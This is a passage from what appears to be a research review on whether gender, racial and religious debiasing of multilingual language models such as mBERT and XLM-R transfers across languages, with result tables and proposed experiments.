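If some directions belong to one language, a natural remedy is to include more languages when looking for them. Shao and colleagues developed their projection method, IMSAE (Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure), for this purpose. For each group of languages in turn, it computes

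Ω = Σ x zᵀ

where x is the vector of a text and z encodes the attribute, such as the gender of the person described. It then removes the direction along which the two are most strongly related. For gender, this is roughly the line between the average male and the average female vector. The method starts with all the languages together and then goes through them one at a time.

The separate rounds matter because pooling the languages gives an average direction that matches neither language exactly. Suppose the average male and female vectors differ by (4, 2, 0) in English and (4, 0, 2) in French. The pooled difference is (4, 1, 1). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (0, 1, −1) in English and (0, −1, 1) in French, so both languages still encode gender, with opposite signs. A second round on English alone removes the remaining difference from both. A third language that encoded gender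 in a fourth coordinate would keep that information, because neither removed direction includes that coordinate.

On the profession task, mBERT's average gaps between men and women hid large differences between languages. Here are the separate figures, in percentage points.

| Language | No removal | Directions from the same language | From English only | From all three languages | From the other two languages |
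|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.4 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| German | 27.6 | 27.3 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 25.7 |
| French | 22.8 | 19.4 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 22.2 |

The French results fit what the geometry suggests. Fine-tuning on French data reduced the French gap by more than three points, whether or not the other languages were included, while fine-tuning on only English and German data reduced it by 0.6 points. The English results follow the same pattern.

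German is an exception, because its own directions did almost nothing, while the English ones reduced the gap by 4.5 points. Gonen and colleagues left German out of their study because they found too few biographies, and a small sample may also have made the German figures here less reliable. Even so, these results don't show that directions from the target language always work best.

The separate rounds didn't help in mBERT either. Pooling all three languages and removing a single direction gave an average gap of 19.5 points, the same as the full procedure.

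Shao and colleagues also tested generative models, which write text instead of filling in blanks. In the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, the French gap fell from 25.0 to 21.3 points with data in all three languages, but only to 24.5 without French. The German gap fell from 26.8 to 22.2 with German data and rose to 27.2 without it. The need for target-language data therefore extends to newer, larger models.

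Shao and colleagues saw larger effects when they tried to remove a different attribute, an author's reputation, from mBERT's vectors. They used posts from the programming site Stack Overflow and related sites, and wanted a classifier to judge whether a post was helpful without favouring well-known users. Using only English and Russian data, they reduced the gap between high- and low-reputation authors in Portuguese from 16.2 to 1.7 points, but the classifier's accuracy dropped from 78.3% to 58.6%. Reputation on these sites depends largely on votes for helpful posts, so removing information about reputation also damages information about helpfulness.

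Data from English and Portuguese had almost no effect in Russian (18.0 before and 17.9 after). Shao and colleagues suggest that Russian's Cyrillic script, case system and word order may interfere. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why English and Russian together worked so well for Portuguese when directions from a single other language had no effect on average.

### Making the languages more alike

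Peng and colleagues took the opposite approach and moved the vectors into a shared space, where more directions should match. They first plotted the original vectors of Aya Expanse, a generative model, for 100 sentences in four languages. The vectors clustered by language, even though each sentence had a translation in each of the other three clusters.

The network that creates the shared space has one part that compresses the vectors of every language and a separate part for each language that expands them. During training, it learns to rebuild both a sentence's original vector and its translation's vector from the same compressed vector. It can only do this well if an English sentence and its German translation have similar compressed vectors, which should also make the gender directions of the two languages similar.

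The INLP results show how much this changed, measured as average distance from neutrality on CrowS-Pairs. All the directions came from English text.

| Language | No debiasing | INLP on the original vectors | INLP in the shared space |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 13.61 | 7.50 |
| French | 16.94 | 15.28 | 10.56 |
| German | 11.39 | 13.33 | 6.67 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.67 | 5.83 |

On the original vectors, English INLP made German and Dutch slightly worse. In the shared space, it cut the average distance in the three other languages by almost half, from 14.8 to 7.7.

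We would expect this if transfer fails because the directions don't match. But English also improved far more in the shared space, and its directions match by definition, so better alignment can't be the whole explanation. As with SentenceDebias, the compression itself may account for some of the improvement.

### The amount of text in a language

The most detailed study of why some languages benefit more than others is also about generative models. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández fine-tuned several models on English text and tested them in up to 20 languages. One of their datasets, Panda, resembles CDA text because it contains sentences in which people have changed the gender, ethnicity or age of the person described.

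They compared the improvement in each language with how similar the language is to English in grammar, geography and language family, how much its word pieces overlap with those of English, and how similar translated sentences are inside the model. They also used each language's share of Common Crawl to estimate how much text in that language the training data contained.

That share was the best predictor overall, but mainly for toxicity, meaning insults, threats and similar language. In the Gemma and Llama models, its correlation with the change in toxicity was between −0.30 and −0.60, so toxicity fell more in languages with more text. For social bias on CrowS-Pairs, the correlation was significant in only one of six models and ranged from −0.55 to 0.40. It was positive in both versions of Gemma, so languages with more text tended to benefit less.

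The amount of text in a language could plausibly affect how well debiasing carries over, but this study doesn't establish that it does. CrowS-Pairs covered only eight languages besides English, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. XLM-R also improved less in Hindi than in Punjabi, even though Hindi has far more text, which is a reason for caution.

Some of the apparent transfer also seems to have been damage to the models. Fine-tuning on Panda made them worse at answering questions and more likely to reply in the wrong language. On a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 improved in English only on age and gender, which Panda covers. In Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, most other kinds of bias fell as well. Transfer of what the model learned about age and gender would not obviously explain why unrelated biases fell more in Dutch than in English, but a weaker command of Dutch could.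 Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing in the language where people will use the model, particularly if that language has little training text.

### From projection to fine-tuning

Applying this geometry to CDA or dropout debiasing is an inference. Gonen and colleagues removed directions from mBERT's output vectors without changing its weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and none of these studies examined how that affects the shared and language-specific directions.

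The inference is reasonable because the predictions that fine-tuning tries to correct are computed from the same vectors. English CDA trains the model to stop using gender clues that occur in English text. Some of those clues lie along directions shared with Hindi or French, so those languages should benefit a little. Clues that exist only in Hindi are absent from the English training data, so the model isn't trained to stop using them. This would explain why adding target-language text helped XLM-R much more than English text alone.

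This explanation doesn't account for all the results. If English training simply missed the Hindi gender directions, Hindi bias should stay the same or fall slightly, but mBERT's bias scores rose in five of the six Indian languages. Fine-tuning can also change how the model processes Hindi in ways unrelated to gender directions. The cosine measurements cover only gender in mBERT, for three European languages. Race and religion may not have strong shared directions at all, and no comparable cosines exist for XLM-R.

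Researchers could test this inference directly, with little compute by current standards, by running INLP on mBERT in English and French, fine-tuning the model on English CDA text, and running INLP again. If the inference is right, the first few French directions should predict gender stereotypes less well than before, and the later ones about as well. The test would need sentences like "___ is a lawyer", where the only clue to gender is a stereotype, because a debiased model should still associate "she" with a woman.

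## Bias in classifiers trained in one language and used in another

Because English examples are plentiful, developers often use them to train a classifier built on mBERT or XLM-R, then run it on Japanese or Spanish text. Three studies from 2020 to 2023 measured bias in such systems. Researchers tried to reduce the bias in only one of the studies, and they debiased simple word vectors, not mBERT or XLM-R.

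A classifier trained in one language and used in another can pick up bias from its encoder's pretraining, from its labelled examples, or from the transfer itself. The labelled examples might be biased if, for instance, English reviews that mention women have lower ratings. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) illustrates bias from transfer with the Japanese word *gaijin*, which means roughly "foreigner" but sounds more negative. English reviews can't teach a classifier how to treat that difference.

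### One pair of sentences through a classifier

The classifiers in that study predict how many stars a review gives, from one to five. A test for gender bias works like this (the probabilities are invented):

1. mBERT turns "The conversation with him was irritating" into a vector.
2. A classification layer, trained on rated reviews, turns the vector into a probability for each rating. Two stars gets 0.5 and one star gets 0.4, so the prediction is two stars.
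3. The program repeats this with "her" in place of "him". The vector is slightly different, and now one star gets 0.5 and two stars 0.4. The prediction is one star.
4. The program subtracts the second rating from the first, which gives 2 − 1 = 1.

The bias score is the average over all N pairs:

bias = (1/N) Σ (rating with the male word − rating with the female word)

A positive score means bias against women. For race, the sentences contrast a minority with the majority. Earlier tests of English systems typically found an average bias of no more than 0.12 on this scale. An average of 0.12 could mean that 12 reviews in every 100 lose one star, or that three in every 100 drop from five stars to one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore also looked at which ratings changed and what they changed to.

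### Swapping the encoder, then the reviews

They built three systems for each language, so that they could separate the effect of multilingual pretraining from that of English reviews.

| System | Encoder | Reviews used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Single-language | BERT for the target language | 200,000 in the target language |
| Intermediate | mBERT | 200,000 in the target language |
| Cross-lingual | mBERT | About two million in English |

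Each system was trained five times, and the majority vote of the five runs was used. The tests had 3,000 to 5,000 sentence pairs per language. They covered gender in English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, and race or immigrant background in all of these except Chinese.

The cross-lingual system was more biased than the single-language one in five of the nine comparisons (gender in Japanese, English and Chinese, and race in German and Spanish) and about equally biased in the other four. In Japanese, the single-language system had almost no gender bias, while the cross-lingual one was clearly biased against men. Racial bias never favoured the minority.

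Most of the change in bias appeared when mBERT replaced the single-language encoder. The main exceptions were gender bias in Chinese and racial bias in Spanish, where the English reviews made the bigger difference. In Chinese, the errors also became more extreme, with ratings often jumping between one and five stars.

The English reviews outnumbered the others ten to one, so the last step of the comparison changes the amount of training data as well as its language. The researchers report the cross-lingual system's accuracy only on English reviews, so we don't know how accurate it was on Japanese ones. For English text, the "cross-lingual" system was both trained and run on English, so its extra gender bias can't come from moving between languages.

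Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues didn't test any debiasing methods or use XLM-R, but they did test distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. In the cross-lingual setting, these had less racial bias but more gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese.

### Sentiment training in five languages at once

Levy and colleagues tested mBERT and XLM-R Base, again without any debiasing. Their classifiers only distinguish positive from negative text. They trained each model on English, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hebrew together, so every test language was also a training language. The study therefore tests the effect of mixing languages in training, which isn't quite the same as training a model in one language and using it in another.

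Professional translators produced the test sentences from 63 templates. The score for each template is the standard deviation, across groups, of the probability of "positive". If a sentence gets 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with three religions, the score is 0.08. A score of 0 means the probability is the same for every group.

Neither model was less biased than the other overall. XLM-R's predictions varied more than mBERT's between racial groups in all five languages (in English, about 0.10 against 0.03), but less between religions and nationalities. For almost every attribute, both models' predictions varied most between groups in Hebrew, which was also the language in which they classified ordinary text worst. Weak command of a language went with larger differences between groups here, whereas on masked-word tests it can make a model look fair.

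The favoured groups also depended on the language. mBERT rated sentences about Italian women 0.118 above the average across nationalities in Italian, but 0.013 below it in English. Fine-tuning on an English debiasing set does not train a model to remove a preference that appears only in Italian.

To measure the effect of mixing languages, the researchers also trained mBERT on each language separately. The table gives the score after training on one language and after training on all five, averaged over sentences about women and men.

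| Test language | Race | Religion | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Spanish | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.08 → 0.12 |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
| Italian | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.10 |
| Hebrew | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.08 → 0.18 |

The average rose by about 40%, from 0.075 to 0.106. Some of this increase probably comes from the mixture of sources. The English, Spanish and Chinese texts were Amazon reviews, the Hebrew ones were comments on politicians' Facebook pages, and the Italian ones were tweets and hotel reviews. When the researchers used only the Amazon reviews, the differences in predicted sentiment shrank.

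The scores may also be unstable. Levy and colleagues say they use the same five-language mBERT model throughout, but its Spanish race score for sentences about women is 0.035 in one table and 0.127 in another. That gap is larger than every change in the table above except the one for nationality in Hebrew.

### Occupations and a debiased English space

*Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) is the oldest of these studies and the only one that includes debiasing. The researchers collected online biographies in English, Spanish, German and French, removed names and pronouns, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over occupations.

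Most of Zhao and colleagues' classifiers used fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Each language has its own vectors, so researchers have to align them by mapping one language's vectors into another's space so that translations end up close together. Zhao and colleagues removed gender bias from the English vectors with an earlier projection method, then aligned the other languages to this debiased English space.

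They first measured the bias in the vectors themselves:

bias = average over occupations of |d(male form, male words) − d(female form, female words)|

Here d is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). In Spanish, the formula compares the distance from "doctor" to words like "él" (he) with the distance from "doctora" to words like "ella" (she). Alignment to ordinary English raised the Spanish score from 0.080 to 0.089, while alignment to debiased English lowered it to 0.067. The German score rose from 0.108 to 0.112 with ordinary English and fell to 0.088 with debiased English. The French score rose from 0.094 to 0.103 with ordinary English and fell to 0.091 with debiased English.

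The classifiers followed the same pattern. The first three columns of figures show the accuracy gap, in percentage points, for classifiers trained and tested in the same language. The last two show it for classifiers trained first on English and then on a smaller amount of text in the target language, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

| Language | Original vectors | Aligned to English | Aligned to debiased English | From English, ordinary space | From English, debiased space |
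|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6.6 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| German | 10.4 | 15.4 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| French | 11.6 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 5.4 |

Debiasing English reduced bias in a task in all three other languages, and the gap fell by 16% to 32% in the classifiers that started from English. Their accuracy also fell, by about two points in Spanish and French and six in German, from a starting level below 40%. The large German improvement in the same-language columns calls for some caution, because the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of only about 540 biographies, about 150 of them of women.

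Zhao and colleagues recommend aligning to a language with grammatical gender instead, arguing that this reduces bias more. For classifiers trained in English, this was true only when they were used in Spanish, where alignment to German reduced the gap to 4.1 points. In German and French, alignment to debiased English gave the smallest gap.

All of these classifiers were trained on some text in the target language, so none of them was zero-shot. The method also depends on an alignment step that mBERT doesn't have, so it can't be applied to mBERT without modification.

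The researchers tested mBERT on the same task, but without debiasing it. Training it on English before the target language raised the accuracy gap from 4.2 to 5.5 points in Spanish, from 4.9 to 7.5 in German and from 8.8 to 9.0 in French. A shortage of German text can't explain the German increase, because both versions used all the German text.

### Debias first, then train the classifier

The next step is to debias mBERT or XLM-R by fine-tuning in English, train a classifier on the debiased model, and measure the classifier's bias in German. Very few studies have tried anything like this. The closest is a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues on four Indian languages, but it combines accuracy and fairness into one score, so the effect on bias alone can't be separated out.

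No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to fill the gap. Zhou and Lu and the researchers behind *Multiple-Debias* fine-tuned the models but scored only their word predictions. Shao and colleagues did measure tasks, but with projection methods on mBERT's vectors. Besides their own method, they tried INLP and SentenceDebias on the occupation task. These are the gaps between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the right profession, with gender directions from English:

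| Language | No debiasing | INLP | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| German | 27.6 | 25.4 | 25.2 |
| French | 22.8 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

German bias fell by about 9%, and bias in the other languages hardly changed. The same method, English SentenceDebias, had a much larger effect on the same model, mBERT, in the masked-word tests of Reusens and colleagues, where it moved the German gender score from 60.9% to 51.7%, most of the way to neutral. The comparison is loose because the two studies may have computed their gender directions from different text.

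In the hate-speech task, removing directions from a single other language made no difference on average. Removing directions from all four other languages in every combination lowered the average gap from 7.0 to 4.6 points over 18 language-attribute pairs, although the gap grew in seven of them. The gender gap shrank least, from 6.7 to 5.6 points.

### Why better word predictions may not help a classifier

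Experiments on English models show that this mismatch is common. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) compared seven models from the BERT family with versions debiased separately by CDA, dropout debiasing and a third method. Debiasing generally lowered bias on three masked-word measures, including CrowS-Pairs, but tended to raise it on two of three tasks, predicting occupations and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

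They then checked whether the measures rank the 28 models in the same order, using Kendall's τ:

τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

For CrowS-Pairs and the occupation task, τ was −0.17. In about 58 of every 100 pairs of models, the one with the lower CrowS-Pairs score had the larger gap between men and women. This result is within the range of chance, so a developer could learn essentially nothing from a CrowS-Pairs score about which model would be fairer at this task. Delobelle and colleagues also found that CrowS-Pairs correlated less with occupation bias than some other measures did.

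One cause of the bias is that classifiers relearn it during task training. If 90% of the nurses in the training biographies are women, gender is a useful clue to the occupation, and training strengthens whatever gender information the encoder still has. Labels can also teach bias. For example, labelling "A woman is walking" as following from "A nurse is walking" teaches the classifier that nurses are women. Kaneko and colleagues tested two of the models every 500 steps of task training and found that bias rose in both the original and debiased versions.

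Studies disagree on whether debiasing fades in this way. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) is the main work suggesting that it lasts, but its researchers debiased the model while training it on a related task, so the debiasing targeted the vectors that a later classifier would use. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) supports the view that it fades, having found that debiasing before task training had limited effects in tasks involving occupations and toxic comments.

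The tests also measure different things. Kaneko and colleagues appear to have used all of CrowS-Pairs, including the examples about race and religion, while their tasks concerned only gender. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation between bias in a model and bias in a task disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers measured the model's bias on a dataset other than the task's.

Measures of bias in word vectors and in applications correlate better on some tasks when the two tests are more closely matched. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) challenged the assumption that debiasing word vectors makes applications fairer. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated that work using the same words in both tests, and found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun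 refers to, but little or none for detecting hate speech.

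## How mBERT and XLM-R differ

After CDA fine-tuning, XLM-R usually becomes somewhat less biased in languages other than the source language, while mBERT often stays the same or gets worse. Two studies, Vashishtha et al. and *Multiple-Debias*, provide the most direct evidence, since each put both models through the same training.

The table shows the percentage change in each study's own bias score, so a minus sign means less measured bias. If a row has figures for both models, they come from the same study.

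| Study | Source language | mBERT, source language | mBERT, other languages | XLM-R, source language | XLM-R, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauscher and colleagues (adapters) | English | −63% | −39% | – | – |
| Vashishtha and colleagues | English | −23% | +2% | −22% | −5% |
| Reusens and colleagues | English | +120% | +5% | – | – |
| Reusens and colleagues | French | −10% | +3% | – | – |
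| Reusens and colleagues | German | −32% | +2% | – | – |
| Reusens and colleagues | Dutch | −17% | −14% | – | – |
| Zhou and Lu | English | – | – | −13% | −5% |
| *Multiple-Debias*, gender | Not stated | – | +112% | – | −54% |
| *Multiple-Debias*, race | Not stated | – | +29% | – | +37% |
| *Multiple-Debias*, religion | Not stated | – | +20% | – | −33% |

The sizes of the changes aren't comparable between studies, and some of the large percentage changes are calculated from small starting values (the +112% is a rise from 4.71 to 9.97 points). If the CDA in *Multiple-Debias* used text in the tested languages, its rows don't measure transfer between languages.

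mBERT's average score rose in all four rows that include both models, while XLM-R's fell in three of them. The averages cover 18 separate scores for each model, of which 13 fell for XLM-R and five for mBERT.

Race is the exception, because both models got worse on average. Each increase comes from a single language. XLM-R's distance from neutral rose from 0 to 12.5 points in Chinese, while its average across the other languages fell slightly, from 10.5 to 10.2. mBERT's distance rose from 3.3 to 20.0 points in Japanese, while its average across the other languages fell from 8.2 to 5.4. The race averages are therefore weak evidence about either model.

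mBERT also does better than the table suggests when the source language isn't English. Leaving out English as a target, where mBERT had no clear bias to remove, CDA in French, German or Dutch lowered the bias in another language in five of six cases. CDA in English did so in one of three. Together with the adapter result in German, this means that debiasing can carry over in mBERT, at least between European languages.

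### Which differences exceed the noise

Across the six Indian languages, XLM-R's average change on the DisCo scale was better than mBERT's by 0.058. This difference is more than three times its standard error of 0.017, which is based on the spread between the languages.

On CrowS-Pairs, XLM-R's average change was better by 9.0 points for gender and 8.4 for religion, and worse by 0.9 for race. There are two sources of noise to allow for:

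- If 15% of 120 sentence pairs change sides, the standard error of a change is 3.5 points in one language. Averaged over four languages, and for a difference between two models, it is about 2.5 points. (This treats the languages as independent. They aren't quite, since the sentences are translations of each other.)
- Repeated training runs of English BERT differed by roughly three points, which gives 3 × √2 = 4.2 points for a difference between two models.

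The combined standard error is √(2.5² + 4.2²) = 4.9 points, so the gender and religion differences are both slightly less than two standard errors. The gender difference also depends heavily on Spanish and shrinks to 3.1 points without it. The religion difference is more consistent across languages, since mBERT got worse in all four and XLM-R improved in three.

The larger problem is the lack of repeated training runs. The eighteen comparisons come from only a handful of trained models, so an unlucky run of mBERT could affect all the languages at once. If chance alone decided which model did better in each study, XLM-R would do better in both studies a quarter of the time.

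### Starting level

mBERT began with less measured bias in the Indian languages (0.81 against 0.89), so perhaps it had less room to improve. However, its scores for Hindi (0.87) and Bengali (0.93) started high and still rose. XLM-R started at 0.86 in Gujarati and Marathi, and both scores fell.

A straight line fitted to mBERT's results for its six Indian languages predicts a change of +0.007 for a language that starts at 0.89. XLM-R changed by −0.042 from that level, so its higher starting level explains little of the gap between the two models.

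The religion scores in *Multiple-Debias* support the same conclusion. Both models started about 16 points from neutral, with mBERT slightly further away, but only XLM-R improved. mBERT also does not always start lower, since Zhou and Lu found a higher NBS for mBERT than for XLM-R in all five of their languages.

The starting level does matter for single scores near neutral, such as XLM-R's Chinese race score, which could only get worse.

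### How much text each model saw

XLM-R's training data had far more text in Indian languages than mBERT's. *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020) groups mBERT's languages by the size of their compressed Wikipedia archives. Conneau and colleagues list the amount of web text for each language in XLM-R. The percentages in brackets are relative to English.

| Language | Wikipedia archive (mBERT) | Web text (XLM-R) | mBERT's change after English CDA | XLM-R's change after English CDA |
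|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5 GB | 300.8 GiB | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Hindi | 88–177 MB (0.6–1.1%) | 20.2 GiB (6.7%) | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Tamil | 88–177 MB (0.6–1.1%) | 12.2 GiB (4.1%) | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Bengali | 88–177 MB (0.6–1.1%) | 8.4 GiB (2.8%) | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| Marathi | 44–88 MB (0.3–0.6%) | 2.8 GiB (0.9%) | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gujarati | 22–44 MB (0.1–0.3%) | 1.9 GiB (0.6%) | −0.05 | −0.04 |
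| Punjabi | 22–44 MB (0.1–0.3%) | 0.8 GiB (0.3%) | +0.01 | −0.09 |

The Wikipedia figures are compressed sizes, several times smaller than the text itself, so it's safer to compare the percentages. XLM-R's largest advantage over mBERT in the amount of text relative to English was in Hindi, the one language where XLM-R's score didn't improve. In Punjabi, where XLM-R improved most, the two models had about the same share of text relative to English. mBERT improved only in Gujarati, one of the two languages here for which it had the least text.

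The amount of training text doesn't predict which languages benefit, but it could still explain why the models differ if debiasing carries over only to languages with some minimum amount. Conneau and colleagues found that a BERT model usually needs at least a few hundred mebibytes of text. All six languages have that much in XLM-R's training data, but the smaller ones probably don't in mBERT's. Wu and Dredze found that mBERT was much worse than simpler systems at recognising names in the 30% of its languages with the least text, a group that includes Gujarati and Punjabi.

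mBERT's gender score in *Multiple-Debias* got worse in both German and Spanish. A shortage of text can't be the reason in these languages, though, since each has a Wikipedia archive of 2.8 to 5.7 GB.

The kind of training text may matter as well as the amount. Conneau and colleagues trained models of the same design on seven languages, once with Wikipedia and once with web text. After fine-tuning on English XNLI examples, the Wikipedia model averaged 71.8% and the web model 76.2%. In Swahili the gap was over ten points. Web text therefore helped the skill carry over between languages, but the researchers didn't measure bias.

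### Vocabulary and size

mBERT and XLM-R Base have layers of the same size, and both share them among about a hundred languages, so neither property can explain the difference.

XLM-R's vocabulary is more than twice as large as mBERT's. Conneau and colleagues kept the layers the same and increased the vocabulary from 128,000 to 512,000 pieces, which raised XNLI accuracy by more than three points. A smaller vocabulary splits words into more pieces, which could directly affect bias tests. For example, when mBERT fills a Tamil blank in Multilingual DisCo, its predictions may be fragments of words more often than XLM-R's. Nobody appears to have tested how vocabulary size affects debiasing.

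The models also differ in how long they were trained, how they split text into tokens and whether their training included next-sentence prediction. Conneau and colleagues considered mBERT undertrained. Because there are so many differences, comparing the two finished models can't show which difference matters.

### Whether English training pulls the languages apart

CDA in English can only help in Spanish if the model represents English and Spanish text in similar ways. Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, measured this match, called alignment, in both models:

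1. They took translated sentences and used a dictionary to find pairs of words such as "dog" and "perro".
2. The model turned each word, in its sentence, into a vector.
3. For each English word, a program searched for the nearest vector among the sampled words of both languages.
4. The score was the share of words whose nearest neighbour was the correct translation. If "dog" was closer to "cat" than to "perro", it counted as a miss.

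They repeated the test after fine-tuning on one of three English tasks, with five random seeds each. The table shows the last layer's score after fine-tuning divided by its score before. A value of 0.10 means that nine tenths of the correct matches disappeared.

| English task | Model | Arabic | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | mBERT | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
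| Labelling parts of speech | XLM-R Base | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1.69 |
| Finding names | mBERT | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Finding names | XLM-R Base | 6.88 | 1.22 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 22.99 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | mBERT | 6.65 | 1.99 | 2.08 | 2.45 | 6.85 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | XLM-R Base | 12.17 | 2.01 | 2.55 | 3.67 | 28.58 |

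XLM-R kept or gained more than mBERT in all 15 comparisons, although the two were practically equal in Spanish on the last task. Its huge gains started from very low scores. No score can exceed 100%, so a 28.58-fold increase means XLM-R matched at most 3.5% of the Chinese words before fine-tuning. The results therefore show only that English training disturbed the alignment between languages less in XLM-R than in mBERT, not that XLM-R's languages were better aligned to begin with.

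Gaschi and colleagues suggest that larger models withstand fine-tuning better. That may be true of XLM-R Large, but it's a doubtful explanation for XLM-R Base, whose layers are no larger than mBERT's.

Longer training didn't cause the damage either. Based on the dataset sizes, labelling parts of speech took about 2,000 training steps and made alignment collapse, while judging sentences took about 61,000 and improved it. So 50,000 steps of CDA wouldn't necessarily pull the languages apart. That depends on how training a model to predict hidden words affects alignment, which this study didn't test. It might be one of the more harmful tasks because, like labelling parts of speech, it concerns individual words.

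Findings on mBERT's other layers are less worrying. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) replaced the weights of two layers at a time with random ones, then fine-tuned the model to analyse English grammar. Doing this to layers 1 and 2 lowered the score by only 1.0 point in English but by an average of 15.8 points in other languages. Doing it to the last two layers lowered the English score by almost nothing and slightly improved the scores in other languages. They also found that sentences and their translations had the most similar vectors around layer 5, and that fine-tuning largely preserved this similarity.

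Both results can be true. Gaschi and colleagues also found that the damage was mostly in layers near the end, while the similarity that Muller and colleagues consider essential for transfer develops in earlier layers. But CrowS-Pairs and DisCo use the model's word predictions, which come directly from the last layer, so damage there could still affect the bias scores.

Disturbed alignment is a plausible reason why English CDA does little for mBERT in other languages, but it doesn't directly explain why some scores rise. Neither study measured alignment after CDA, and the evidence on Indian languages is limited. Gaschi and colleagues tested no Indian languages. Muller and colleagues included Hindi and report the same trends across all their target languages, but only for mBERT and labelled tasks.

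### Swapped words or extra training?

Dropout debiasing, which swaps no words, lowered XLM-R's NBS in the four other languages by 4.3% on average, close to CDA's 5.1%. CDA's word swaps may therefore have contributed little to XLM-R's improvement outside English.

In mBERT, dropout debiasing in English lowered the average distance from neutral in French, German and Dutch by 4%, while CDA raised it by 5%. If English training in general made mBERT's languages less aligned and so blocked transfer, dropout debiasing should have failed too. The 4% drop is only weak evidence against the alignment explanation, because it amounts to half a point on a noisy test.

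### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The starting level of bias and layer size are poor explanations for the difference between mBERT and XLM-R. Chance, alignment, training text and vocabulary are still possible explanations, but nobody has tested how the last three affect debiasing.

A better comparison would give mBERT and XLM-R Base the same English sentences for the same number of steps. One copy of each model would train on text with swapped words, and a control copy on the unaltered text. The names in the training text shouldn't appear in the test. The quantity to measure in each target language is

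D = (XLM-R with swaps − XLM-R control) − (mBERT with swaps − mBERT control)

The control could completely change how we read the Indian results. Below, the scores before training and after swapped text are the real averages, and the control scores are invented:

| Model | Before | After unaltered text | After swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| mBERT | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

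In this case the swaps lowered the score by 0.02 in both models, and D is zero. Debiasing would carry over equally well in both, and the whole difference in the published scores would come from the extra training.

Each of the four versions needs several random seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, then with n seeds

standard error of D = 2σ / √n

With a standard deviation of three points on CrowS-Pairs, five seeds give a standard error of 2.7 points. This takes 20 training runs and can detect a difference of about 5.4 points, not counting noise from the choice of test sentences.

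The target languages should include some with plenty of text in both models' training data, such as German and Spanish, and some with little, such as Bengali and Punjabi. Every model should be tested on CrowS-Pairs, DisCo and how well it predicts ordinary text. Testing after 1,250, 10,000 and 50,000 steps would show whether mBERT's scores get worse as English training continues.

Measuring alignment at the same points would show whether it falls before transfer fails. To test whether weak alignment causes the failure, researchers could first train mBERT to bring translated words closer together. Gaschi and colleagues did this before fine-tuning on English, and mBERT's average accuracy at labelling parts of speech in other languages rose from 74.3% to 78.2%. If English CDA then lowered bias in Spanish in the realigned mBERT but not in the ordinary one, alignment would be the likely reason.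 The realigned model would need its own control, fine-tuned on unaltered text.

Separating the effect of training text from that of vocabulary requires new models, but they can be small. Wu and Dredze trained BERT models from scratch on one or two languages in about 20 hours each on a single graphics card. Four models trained on English and Hindi would cover every combination of Wikipedia or web text with a small or large vocabulary. If English CDA lowered Hindi bias only in the two web-text models, the training text would be the likely cause. If it did so only in the two models with large vocabularies, the likely cause would be vocabulary.
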